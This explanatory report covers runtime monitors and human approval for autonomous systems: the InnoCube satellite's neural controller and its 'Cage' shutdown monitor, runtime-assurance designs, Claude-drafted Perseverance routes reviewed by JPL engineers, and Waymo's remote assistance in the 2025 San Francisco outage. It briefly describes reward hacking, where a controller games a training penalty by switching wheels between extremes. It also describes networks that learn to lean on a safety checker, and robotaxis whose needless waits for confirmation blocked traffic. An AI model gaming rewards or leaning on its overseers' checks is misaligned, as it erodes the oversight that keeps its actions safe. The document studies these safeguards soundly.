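- The controller spins the satellite too fast during a manoeuvre.
- The wheels switch off while still turning fast, and their momentum passes to the satellite.
- Wrong magnetorquer commands gradually spin it up.
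- The satellite turns its main antenna into a blind spot, where operators cannot reach it.
- A faulty network file crashes the software.

Fast rotation could bend the four flexible antenna rods, interrupt radio contact and interfere with solar charging. The Cage uses hard limits and a separate monitor to guard against fast rotation.

The hard limits apply to the wheels' speed and torque. If the network commands a value above a limit, the software substitutes the largest value allowed. For the first test, the team set the speed limit at 1,000 revolutions per minute for two of the wheels and 500 for the wheel that turns the satellite about its long axis. It later raised these limits to 1,500 and 700, still less than a tenth of the 16,400 assumed in the original training.

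These wheel limits also restrict how fast the satellite itself can spin. If everything starts at rest, the original limits keep it to at most about 8 degrees a second about the two short axes and 17 about the long one. The later limits allow about 12 and 24. After the change, the wheel limits alone no longer kept the satellite below 20 degrees a second about its long axis, so the monitor had to prevent faster spins.

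The monitor runs separately from the control loop and compares telemetry with rules that operators upload. If the satellite rotates faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis, the monitor shuts the controller down at once. InnoCube then issues no commands to its wheels or magnetorquers, and after a set period it turns the wheels off to save power. It stays idle until an operator resets and reconfigures the system, so the Würzburg network, unlike Remote Agent, needed a person's approval to start again.

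Idling is safe on InnoCube because the satellite has solar panels on each of its long sides and gains more power than it uses even while tumbling, so it does not have to point at anything to survive. The team could have made the magnetorquers stop a tumble automatically, but judged this unnecessary at the rotation rates it saw. The antenna's blind spots mattered little because the radio link was stronger than expected. To guard against a faulty file, the team made sure that the satellite never loads an uploaded network automatically, so the control software can always restart without it.

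The monitor is independent of the network, but both rely on the satellite's gyroscope, which measures rotation. A gyroscope that read too low could therefore cause errors in both. The limit on wheel speed would still help, because it restricts how much spin the wheels can impart regardless of the gyroscope's reading.

### A limit in training and a limit in orbit

The original network had trained without any limit on rotation. On a large turn it might have passed 20 degrees a second and set off the Cage, so the team trained it further with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees a second. InnoCube's operators had recommended that figure to leave a margin below the shutdown limit. In outline, the program earned at each step:

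reward = progress towards the target − remaining error − rotation − extra for rotation above 10°/s − extra for abrupt commands

Adding a penalty can create a new problem in training. Djebko and colleagues penalised abrupt commands because they feared that the penalty for rotation would lead the network to score well by switching the wheels back and forth between extremes. This would be an example of reward hacking, in which a program earns reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

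The penalty for fast turns applied only during training, so it cannot stop the network from turning the satellite at 12 degrees a second in orbit. It makes such turns unlikely in situations that resemble the simulation, but gives much less assurance elsewhere. The Cage acts on the satellite's measured rotation, whatever caused it, but can only end a bad manoeuvre. The team also needed the penalty because a controller that tripped the Cage every time would be safe but useless.

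### The December manoeuvres

On 17 December 2025 the network carried out seven manoeuvres in one unsupervised run. Djebko and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as settled when the error stayed below one degree on all three axes for at least 15 seconds. The network settled every time, in 44 to 96 seconds. Two days earlier it had completed a run of six more varied turns. The team gave the classical controller the same two lists:

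| Test | Neural network | Classical controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seven manoeuvres, mostly the same turn | Settled in 7, in 44 to 96 s | Settled in 3, in 66 to 74 s |
| Six varied turns | Settled in 6, in 52 to 124 s | Settled in 2, in 78 and 134 s |

This is weak evidence that a network is better than a formula. The classical controller had to point one set of antennas within 90 degrees of a given direction and a reflector within 17 degrees. Nobody had tuned it for a one-degree target or refined it after launch, whereas the network's training gave the largest rewards for getting within about one degree. The classical controller also used the wheels more smoothly. Djebko and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and leave a test of two fully tuned controllers for later.

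The accuracy figures also depend on the gyroscope. InnoCube has no star tracker, a camera that finds a spacecraft's orientation from the stars, so the team measured the error by adding up the gyroscope's readings. Before most manoeuvres, the operators' commands set the software's record of the current orientation to a chosen value, and the network turned the satellite from there. The results therefore show how well the network followed its gyroscope. If the gyroscope drifted, the satellite could have pointed somewhere else without any error appearing in the data.

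More impressively, the network coped with faults that were not in the simulation. When the wheels first switched on, each could take up to about 20 seconds to respond to commands, and they didn't all start together. The measured wheel speed sometimes jumped, in one case by about 185 revolutions per minute, with no change in the satellite's motion. At very low speeds a wheel could stop responding. On 8 December this happened twice in one manoeuvre, which then took 132 seconds to settle, but the network regained control each time the wheel recovered.

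InnoCube was also more magnetic than its builders had expected, so the Earth's magnetic field twisted it. The team had planned to cancel this effect with two sets of magnetorquers, but dropped the necessary software update for safety reasons and used only one set. The simulation had varied the quality of this correction by up to 25 percent, which was enough to cover the change. The team left the simulation of the wheels uncorrected to see whether the network could adapt.

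The controller adapted, but some manoeuvres took longer in orbit than in simulation. The seven manoeuvres of 17 December settled in 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. In orbit, the second took 92 seconds rather than 38, and the fourth took 44 rather than 36. The delay of nearly a minute did no harm here, but it shows that a controller can behave quite differently in orbit than in training even when it succeeds.

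The Cage never had to stop the retrained network, so these flights did not test the Cage against a real failure. They also provide little evidence about the network's reliability. Even if its true failure rate were one in five, 13 successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. Less than two weeks after the first test, the university said the team had shown that AI can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions, but even the fuller December results do not support a claim that broad.

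### Runtime assurance

The Cage is a form of runtime assurance, in which a checker examines each action that a controller proposes and either passes it or substitutes a safe one. The checker does not need to know how the controller works, which is useful for neural networks because engineers can rarely verify them in advance. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers proved one network would always dock a simulated spacecraft and never crash it, but the proof covered only a simple two-dimensional problem.

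The most common design, Simplex, has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The main controller can be a person, as in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). The system takes over from the pilot because a person who has not already noticed the danger would not have time to react in the last seconds before impact.

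Hobbs and colleagues, whose work for the US Air Force concerns satellites that inspect or dock with others, distinguish two ways to intervene. A switching checker predicts where the proposed action will lead. If the path stays within the safe region, the action goes ahead, and otherwise the backup takes control. An optimising checker looks for the smallest correction:

choose the action u that minimises ‖u − proposed action‖², subject to every safety constraint

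To write a constraint, engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. For a satellite that must not exceed 20 degrees a second, h could be 20 minus its rotation rate. The checker then requires

rate of change of h + α(h) ≥ 0

where α(h) is zero at the limit and grows with distance from it. At 5 degrees a second the controller could speed the satellite up quickly, at 19 only gently, and at 20 not at all. Such a checker would let a manoeuvre continue where InnoCube's monitor would end it.

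InnoCube's protection is cruder. When the software reduces an excessive wheel command to the limit, it makes a small correction of the optimising kind. When the monitor shuts the network down, it switches to a backup that does nothing. The monitor also reacts after a limit has been crossed instead of predicting the crossing, which is acceptable only if the limit is well short of damage.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reviews the main methods and finds that optimising checkers of this kind can make commands switch rapidly back and forth and need a lot of computation, whereas Simplex, a simple switch, suits machines with little computing power and little time. InnoCube's control computer fits that description, with a 40-megahertz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory.

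Switching to a backup makes safety depend on the backup, which engineers normally have to verify before use. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks prevented every collision.

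Using a checker during training can also make the controller worse. Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained this way came to rely on the checker to take over in risky situations, unless each intervention reduced their reward. This is another reason to combine a training penalty with a hard limit, as the Würzburg team did, and to start the penalty well before the limit.

People also exert most of their influence through the checker. In the Air Force prototype, an operator can choose among several trained networks but can do little to direct the one that is running. The operator can, however, change the safety limits, switch some off, rank them by priority, and override the network with scripted commands. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet tested whether operators use these controls well.

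### When idling is not safe

InnoCube was a good place to try an untested controller because a mistake would have had minor consequences. The German government gave the controller project about €430,000 and paid for the satellite separately. In January 2026 the University of Würzburg's *One year in space* (2026) reported that InnoCube still worked fully. The university planned further attitude experiments until the project ended in June, after which students would help to run the satellite. The same mistake on a large observatory or communications satellite could mean losing years of work or service, so its operators might first want to run the network in shadow mode, where it computes commands that the spacecraft does not carry out.

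They would also need a different backup. Hobbs and colleagues list constraints for an inspection satellite that include keeping sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun, the battery charged, every component at a tolerable temperature and the antenna in contact with the ground. Each depends on where the satellite points, so switching off its attitude control could cause the damage that the checker was meant to prevent. A satellite that stops steering near another spacecraft may also drift into it. One remedy is for the backup to steer the satellite onto a closed path around the other spacecraft that takes no fuel to maintain, but the backup must then be able to fly it there.

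Even a good backup does more to protect the spacecraft than to ensure that it completes its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticizes most checkers for self-driving vehicles on similar grounds, because they prevent collisions without verifying that the vehicle can still complete its task. InnoCube's monitor would likewise allow a slow, smooth turn to the wrong target. That would waste a few minutes on a test satellite, but on a telescope it could ruin an unrepeatable observation.

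Over a long mission, outside forces gradually speed up the reaction wheels, and a controller has to slow them before they reach their limits. This problem does not arise in 15-minute runs. The Würzburg team left the task out of the network it flew and hopes to test it in longer experiments.

The university suggests that controllers like this one could become vital in deep space, where people are too far away to intervene. The Cage would be less useful there. InnoCube can idle in almost any orientation and still receive the operator's command to reset, but a spacecraft far from Earth usually has to keep its solar panels towards the Sun and an antenna roughly towards the Earth while it waits. If a monitor shut down its network, a second attitude controller would have to do that pointing, and engineers would have to trust that controller to work without the network.

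## Approving AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along routes that an AI model had drafted on Earth. Engineers at JPL reviewed the plans and made some changes before sending them, and the rover then drove without further approval. The engineers confirmed each plan as a whole, including the particular path and the ground it crossed. InnoCube's operators also gave their approval in advance, but they approved a controller and its limits rather than a specific plan.

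### The ordinary routine

The car-sized rover Perseverance has explored Jezero Crater and its surroundings since February 2021. Human planners normally design its drives. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how they study the terrain and the rover's condition, then sketch a route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. They usually place the waypoints no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards. They then send the plan to Mars and see the result later.

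Mars was 362 million kilometres from Earth during the December drives, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so a signal took about 20 minutes each way. Perseverance took two and a half hours to drive the 246 metres of its second AI-planned route. At that speed, it would have covered about 65 more metres between sending a picture of dangerous ground and receiving a command to stop, even if the channel had been open and the operators had replied instantly.

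A parked rover can wait a long time for its next plan. In January 2025, a wildfire near JPL closed the laboratory, and the mission suspended operations for twelve days (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Roving on the Edge*).

When an AI plans a drive, a person reviews the route instead of drawing it. Drawing a route requires looking closely at the ground it crosses, and a reviewer should look just as closely but can approve the route without doing so.

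### From orbital images to rover commands

JPL ran the demonstration with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The engineers first gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed ground-slope data and images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars, and picked out features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples.

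Claude built a path from ten-metre segments, reviewed its draft and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which NASA developed for Spirit and Opportunity. Engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that covered more than 500,000 variables. They reviewed and edited the plans before sending them to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

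Claude did all this work on Earth, and the rover received only waypoints and commands, much as it would have from a human planner. If the draft had been poor, the engineers could have discarded it and drawn their own route while the rover stayed parked.

Humans contributed to the plans that reached Mars, so JPL overstated the AI's role when it announced that the AI had created the route "without the input of human route planners". Anthropic reports that engineers made minor changes after looking at ground-level images that Claude had not seen. These images showed sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. The caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* adds that on 10 December the mission's drivers chose the opening stretch themselves, using the rover's own images of the surface ahead. NASA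 later wrote, more accurately, that generative AI helped to plan a route.

JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners may be true of the orbital data, but Claude did not have the ground-level images that made the difference at the ripples. Its performance is more impressive because it planned with less evidence than its reviewers had, but that gap also made their review more necessary.

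### What each check could catch

When Claude reviewed its own draft, it could notice that it had placed a waypoint among boulders. But the review was unlikely to reveal anything that the orbital images didn't show, since Claude had no other view of the ground.

JPL used the simulation to make sure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. It could catch a command that the rover would not accept, or a turn towards a known obstacle, but its results depended on its model of the terrain. If that model treats a patch of loose sand as firm, the simulated rover will cross it safely, however many variables the engineers track.

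The engineers caught the ripples because they had evidence that neither Claude nor the orbital map had. This advantage shrinks with distance, because the rover's cameras show nearby ground best and hills or rocks can hide what lies beyond. Nesnas and colleagues note that Mars rovers have driven hundreds of metres past the ground visible in their operators' images. On such stretches, reviewers must rely largely on orbital images, as Claude did, and could miss similar hazards.

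A reviewer who trusts a competent-looking draft may also miss a hazard that is visible in the images. Psychologists have measured how well people check a machine's proposals, but nobody has published such a measurement for these drives. The edit at the ripples is evidence that the engineers examined at least one difficult spot closely.

The two successful drives are even weaker evidence of reliability than InnoCube's 13 manoeuvres, since a planner whose routes failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row one time in four. The successes also reflect the whole system, including the engineers' changes and the rover's own steering, so they don't show how Claude's unedited route would have performed. To find out, JPL could ask Claude and human planners to draft routes over the same ground, then count the serious corrections reviewers make to each route without knowing who drafted it.

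Anthropic, which sells the model, reports the engineers' forecast that using Claude this way will halve the time needed to plan a route. The saving depends on how long people spend on review. When one person drafts and checks a route, the two tasks overlap, so a team that receives a draft in minutes may still need hours to examine the terrain properly.

JPL has good reason to want to save time. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left the rover's robotic operations team between September 2024 and December 2025, reducing it by 53 percent. Because of budget cuts, the mission could replace only 40 percent of them. A smaller team could use the help, but it also has fewer people who know the terrain well enough to reject a bad route. Anthropic lists less time spent on training among the benefits, but that could become a drawback if planners learn to recognise bad routes mainly by drawing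 routes themselves.

Vandi Verma, JPL's chief engineer for the rover's robotic operations, hopes that generative AI will help rovers make kilometre-long drives with less work for operators. JPL does not yet appear to treat the technology as routine. In October 2026, Verma still described the team as exploring its use for planning routes (*Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*).

### What the rover decides after approval

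Perseverance can depart from the approved line between waypoints, using a program called AutoNav to steer around obstacles. About once every metre, the rover takes a pair of images and uses the difference between them to build a height map of the ground ahead. AutoNav estimates how steep and rough the ground is and searches for a safe path towards the next goal. It can detect hazards up to about 15 metres away, according to Landymore's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*.

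AutoNav and the route planner compensate for each other's limitations. The planner uses orbital images, which can show that a valley ends in a cliff, while AutoNav might drive a long way into the valley before detecting the cliff. AutoNav can avoid rocks too small to appear in those images, so neither the planner nor the reviewer has to account for them in advance, provided there is room to go around them.

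AutoNav must also stay inside the keep-in zones and outside the keep-out zones that operators mark in advance. The annotated image of the 10 December drive shows the planned route, the somewhat different route the rover took, and the keep-in zones. So the engineers had approved an area of ground as well as a route across it, and an area is harder to inspect because every part of it has to be safe.

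After a drive, planners use reconstructions to find out why AutoNav chose one path over another. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, for example, shows the paths that AutoNav compared at each moment on 10 December. With what they learn, planners can mark a new zone or change a limit before the next drive.

Published figures for how much of the driving AutoNav does are inconsistent. Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, from October 2026, says that Perseverance has relied on AutoNav for about 90 percent of its 45.22 kilometres, compared with about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity. Steven Lee, the project manager, also gave 90 percent as the autonomous share in The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*. Maimone and colleagues likewise put autonomous driving at over 90 percent, but their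 breakdown by driving mode, up to 11 December 2025, gives a lower share for the mode in which AutoNav chooses the path:

| Mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around obstacles and keep-out zones | 75.3% |
| Guarded | Checks the terrain and stops at an obstacle | 0.6% |
| Unguarded | Follows the path sent from Earth | 23.4% |

Driving since then can't explain the difference. Perseverance had covered about 42.3 kilometres by that date, so even if AutoNav had steered every metre afterwards, its share would have reached only about 77 percent. The 90 percent figure presumably includes some driving in which the rover processed images but did not choose its own path. The 75 percent figure is the better measure of who decides. People still chose the exact path for nearly a quarter of the distance, though never for more than about 93 metres in one Martian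 day.

Operators also decide when AutoNav may drive. At first they did not let it climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on tests in pure sand. For two months in 2024, the ground was so steep or rocky that AutoNav could not drive anywhere. The team then ran simulations, raised some limits and changed the software, and the rover later climbed slopes of more than 20 degrees under AutoNav. A limit that keeps a rover safe on one kind of ground can stop it on another, so operators have to keep revising the limits they set.

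### Knowing where the zones are

A keep-out zone protects the rover only if the rover can locate itself accurately. Mars has no satellite navigation, so Perseverance tracks its position by visual odometry, which compares successive images to measure how far it has moved. Small errors add up, and on a long drive its position estimate can be wrong by as much as 35 metres, according to JPL's *Mars Global Localization Pinpoints Perseverance's Location*.

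The rover enlarges every keep-out zone by the current uncertainty in its position, as Verma explains in NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* (a sol is a Martian day). If two zones are 60 metres apart and the uncertainty has grown to 25 metres, only 10 metres remain in which to drive. When the uncertainty reaches 30 metres, the corridor closes, and the rover may stop on drivable ground and wait for help.

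Perseverance used to rely on people on Earth to determine its location. After each drive the rover sent back a panorama, mapping experts matched it to pictures from orbit, and the team sent the rover its location along with new instructions. This could take a day or more. In February 2026 the rover began to do the matching itself, with a system called Mars Global Localization. IT-Online reports that the system finds the rover's position to within about 25 centimetres in about two minutes. The rover can then continue along its planned route.

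The system runs on a commercial processor that Perseverance carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. The processor is more than 20 times faster than the rover's main computers, but its memory is not hardened against radiation, and engineers found at least 46 places where a stored value could change by itself. They blocked off the bad memory and made the rover repeat the calculation until two answers agreed, normally to within 10 centimetres. During the first full use, on 2 February, a memory fault made one attempt fail, and the rover accepted the result only after the next two attempts matched.

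Repeating a calculation is a good way to catch a random memory fault. It would be much less effective against an error in the method or the map, because both runs could give the same wrong answer. A wrong position calculated with high confidence would be worse than an uncertain one, because the rover would shrink its safety margins around zones that were in the wrong place.

Onboard localisation also removes an occasion for people to review the route. Previously, when growing uncertainty about its position forced the rover to stop, operators received new pictures and could reconsider the route before approving more of it. NASA now says that the rover can drive "potentially unlimited distances without calling home", so planners have to decide for themselves how far one approval should extend.

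Eurasia Review sensibly proposes that a rover that recovers its position and continues inside the approved corridor is still carrying out the original plan, but that entering ground whose hazards nobody has evaluated may require new approval. A longer corridor takes longer to evaluate. For a three-day drive near the end of Perseverance's first year on Mars, Verma recalls, planners had three times as many path segments to create and evaluate, and had to fit the extra review into a single working day. They also couldn't know exactly where each day's drive would end and the next begin. An AI planner could draft such a plan quickly, but the reviewers would still have to check all three days.

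### Sand under an approved route

In 2009 the Spirit rover got stuck in a sand trap when it broke through a hard crust and sank into the loose, fine material beneath, according to Nesnas and colleagues. R&D World reports that NASA eventually gave up trying to free it, and links the loss to the caution of later route planning.

Spirit's drivers could miss this hazard even with careful planning because it lay under ground that looked solid. Every check on the December 2025 routes could miss such a hazard too. Orbital images and the rover's cameras show only the top of the crust, and a simulation would need to include the weak layer to predict the collapse. AutoNav is good at finding large rocks and steep slopes, but Verma says that it does not detect sand on its own, which is why planners mark sandy areas as keep-out zones where they recognise the sand.

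Being able to wait safely doesn't solve the problem either. The Spirit rover had stopped, and engineers on Earth had time to consider what to do, but the rover stayed stuck.

Perseverance's planners made a similar misjudgement in 2024, with a better result. While choosing a route up the rim of Jezero Crater, they expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be easy because it was only moderately steep and resembled ground that rovers had crossed before. The ground was much looser than it looked. Perseverance slipped so badly that it aborted many of its drives, even after the team had raised the slip limits. The planners noticed rocks showing through on the northern side and got the rover onto firmer ground there by driving it across the slope, backwards, or both.

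The slip limits worked where the approval had failed. The rover calculates slip by comparing its position according to its wheels with its position according to its images:

slip = distance between the two positions ÷ distance the wheels should have covered

At zero slip, the rover moves as far as its wheels turn. At a site called Midtoya, slip exceeded 94 percent, so ten metres of wheel travel would have moved the rover less than about 60 centimetres along a straight path. The team gave up on reaching the site. A slip limit allows the rover to detect the planner's mistake and stop, but only after it has begun to slip.

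Visual odometry can fail. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that the software could not match one image to the next, and two drives stopped early. For the next drive the planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They thought this was safe because the ground had proved firm and the design specifications indicated that the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. This is a good example of informed approval, since the planners relaxed a limit for one stretch of ground and knew how much error the rover could tolerate.

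Researchers are trying to predict slip before the wheels reach bad ground. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained a neural network on images and measurements from 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving. For each patch of ground, the network estimates a median slip and a range, from a low value that slip should exceed nine times in ten to a high one that it should exceed only once in ten. The planner then uses whichever is larger:

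cost = the larger of (median slip) and (high estimate − low estimate)

If the median is 10 percent but the range runs from 5 to 60 percent, the penalty is 55 percent, and the rover avoids the patch because the network's prediction is uncertain. On held-out data from Mars, the network outperformed the existing methods the team compared it with. The team also combined it with AutoNav's path planner on a full-scale test rover on Earth, but had to run the network on a separate computer because the rover's own was too slow.

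The training data contain few examples of bad slips, because Perseverance's planners and AutoNav kept it away from ground that looked dangerous. More computing power won't fill this gap. Chiu and colleagues partly compensate by treating nearby ripples and rocks that the rover avoided as examples of bad ground. The network therefore learns to flag ground that human planners already distrust, but both would mistake a crust like the one that trapped Spirit for safe ground.

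## Driverless taxis that ask remote workers for confirmation

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the streets. The cars could cross a junction with dark traffic lights on their own, but sometimes they first requested confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars reached dark lights at once that the workers fell behind, and cars stood in traffic waiting for an answer. JPL's engineers confirmed one route at a time for a rover that could stay parked for days, whereas Waymo's remote workers share a fleet of thousands, and a taxi may be blocking a road while it waits for them.

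### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, the car's software sends a question and keeps control of the steering and brakes while a person answers. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a mobile data link. Delay matters much more in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 40 miles an hour travels more than five metres in that time. A remote assistant's answer can arrive later than that without causing a crash, provided the software checks that the road is still clear before acting.

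In February 2026 Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its workers can give only information or advice, and most of the others described similar limits:

| Company | What remote workers may do | Remote driving | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | None in service | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
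| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | None | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | None | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest unusual manoeuvres | None | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | None | 200 ms |
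| Aurora | Give information or advice | None | Not disclosed |

These are the companies' own descriptions, though Waymo also had an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, check that its workers assist the cars rather than drive them. Tesla says it allows direct control so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker could make the car move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training.

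Motional uses the simplest form of confirmation. The car stops and sends the remote worker a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the worker approves or replaces with another suggestion. The software then checks the road again and carries out the plan only if it still appears safe.

Waymo's procedure is looser. According to the company's letter to Markey, the software keeps working on the problem after it sends a question, and in the vast majority of cases it finds an answer before a worker replies. The reply then comes too late to affect what the car does, and it serves as confirmation only when the car waits for it. Either way, the workers don't watch the cars for trouble, unlike the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, whose job was to watch and intervene.

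The companies told Markey that their software would reject dangerous advice, but at least once Waymo's did not. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images, but offers no evidence for either explanation. The software may be better at rejecting a path with a cyclist in it, Waymo's example, than a clear path that the law forbids, so the worker's judgement may matter more in the second case.

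### How many workers a fleet needs

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 cars for each worker, although not every car is on the road at once. About half the workers are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. In its letter, Waymo claims that a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the worker takes to review the question, but an average over ordinary days is a poor guide to the longest waits.

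The number of people that a fleet keeps busy depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes:

workers kept busy = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the requests add up to 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep about 8 people busy. If each car sends 20 requests an hour, the fleet needs about 167 people.

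On an ordinary day, a few spare workers are enough to keep waits short. If cars send requests randomly and independently, and handling times vary widely around 30 seconds, the standard formula for telephone queues gives an average wait of about 34 seconds with nine workers and less than two seconds with twelve. Cars meet problems such as double-parked lorries and closed roads at different times, and these even out over a large fleet, which makes a shared pool of workers much cheaper than one worker for each car.

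The saving disappears when all the cars meet the same problem at once. Suppose twelve workers are on duty in the invented fleet when demand rises to 20 requests per car per hour, and every car waits for its answer. The workers can answer 1,440 requests an hour, but demand is 20,000. Once the queue settled, each car would drive for two and a half minutes, then stand still for about 39. About 60 of the 1,000 cars would be moving at any moment.

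Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real fleet, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how well its software performs. That is reasonable, since a cautious car may ask about things it could handle alone, but anyone judging whether the company has enough workers needs that number. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 workers could give at most 8,400 an hour, fewer than three for each of 3,000 cars.

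### The power cut in San Francisco

Three days after the outage, Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sometimes asked remote workers for confirmation first. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, a sharp rise in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that cars idled while they waited.

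City records show what happened on the streets in the meantime. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's transport, police, fire and emergency departments, gives these times:

- At 2:18 p.m. dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation, where the first crew found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in.
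- At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out on a call. A stalled Waymo car in its way delayed it by 40 minutes.
- At 5:32 p.m. firefighters left for another fire. A Waymo car fully blocked the street for one of the units, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.
- At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service.
- Between 6 and 8 p.m. the city received more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day.

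The car at the substation may have stopped for a different reason, since the backlog had probably not built up by then. The later reports suggest that suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets. Waymo still had to get its cars to pull over and then return them to its depots in waves.

According to figures Waymo later released, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. Some accounts, including KQED's, mistake the stoppages for vehicles and report more than 1,500 stalled cars. The car eventually drove on in 96 percent of the stoppages, leaving about 64 in which someone had to retrieve it. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks moved 62 cars and first responders moved two, but the city has records of first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

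The outage caused far less disruption than the near-standstill in the invented example, probably because the cars asked at only some of the dark signals and could often resolve their own questions. In comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for driverless passenger services, Waymo (2026) said that without an expert review of each stoppage, nobody could be certain that a remote worker's help was necessary. Where help was unnecessary, waiting for confirmation delayed the car without making the crossing safer.

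### Why a safe stop became a hazard

A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, so stopping is sensible when one car encounters an odd situation on a quiet street. The passengers can wait, much as a rover can. But a car stopped in a traffic lane obstructs the traffic behind it, and the harm grows with time. If an ambulance is delayed, the patient waiting for it may be harmed within a few minutes.

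The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these counts far too low because staff put running the service ahead of writing reports. It also admits that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

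Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have to free particular cars first. A worker who answers each request separately may approve a sensible move for a car that has no room to make it. To clear the street, someone would then have to look at the whole group and choose the order in which the cars move, which is harder than saying whether one car may cross.

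The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Firefighters can also try hand signals, or speak to a company worker through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the worker can't move the car remotely, the company can release it to the firefighters, who then have to leave their own work to drive it away.

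The delay that mattered was the wait for a free worker, much like a satellite's wait for its next ground pass. Some cars waited for minutes, while a message from the Philippines takes only a tenth of a second longer than one from an American centre. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city's supervisors, its elected legislators, that the workers' location had made no difference in the outage, and the figures support him as far as signal delay goes.

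Several companies plan for a lost connection by having the vehicle pull over. Zoox and Waymo say that their cars can do this without help, and Aurora's trucks should pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers. A taxi that is still connected but gets no answer to its question needs a similar rule that makes it clear the lane after a set time. Parked cars along the kerb or surrounding traffic may prevent it from pulling over, so it is best to leave the lane before the queue of requests gets long.

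### What Waymo changed

Within days of the outage, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. Waymo was replacing many separate confirmations with one decision for the whole area, and moving towards letting the cars act without confirmation, as Starlink satellites do when they avoid other objects in orbit.

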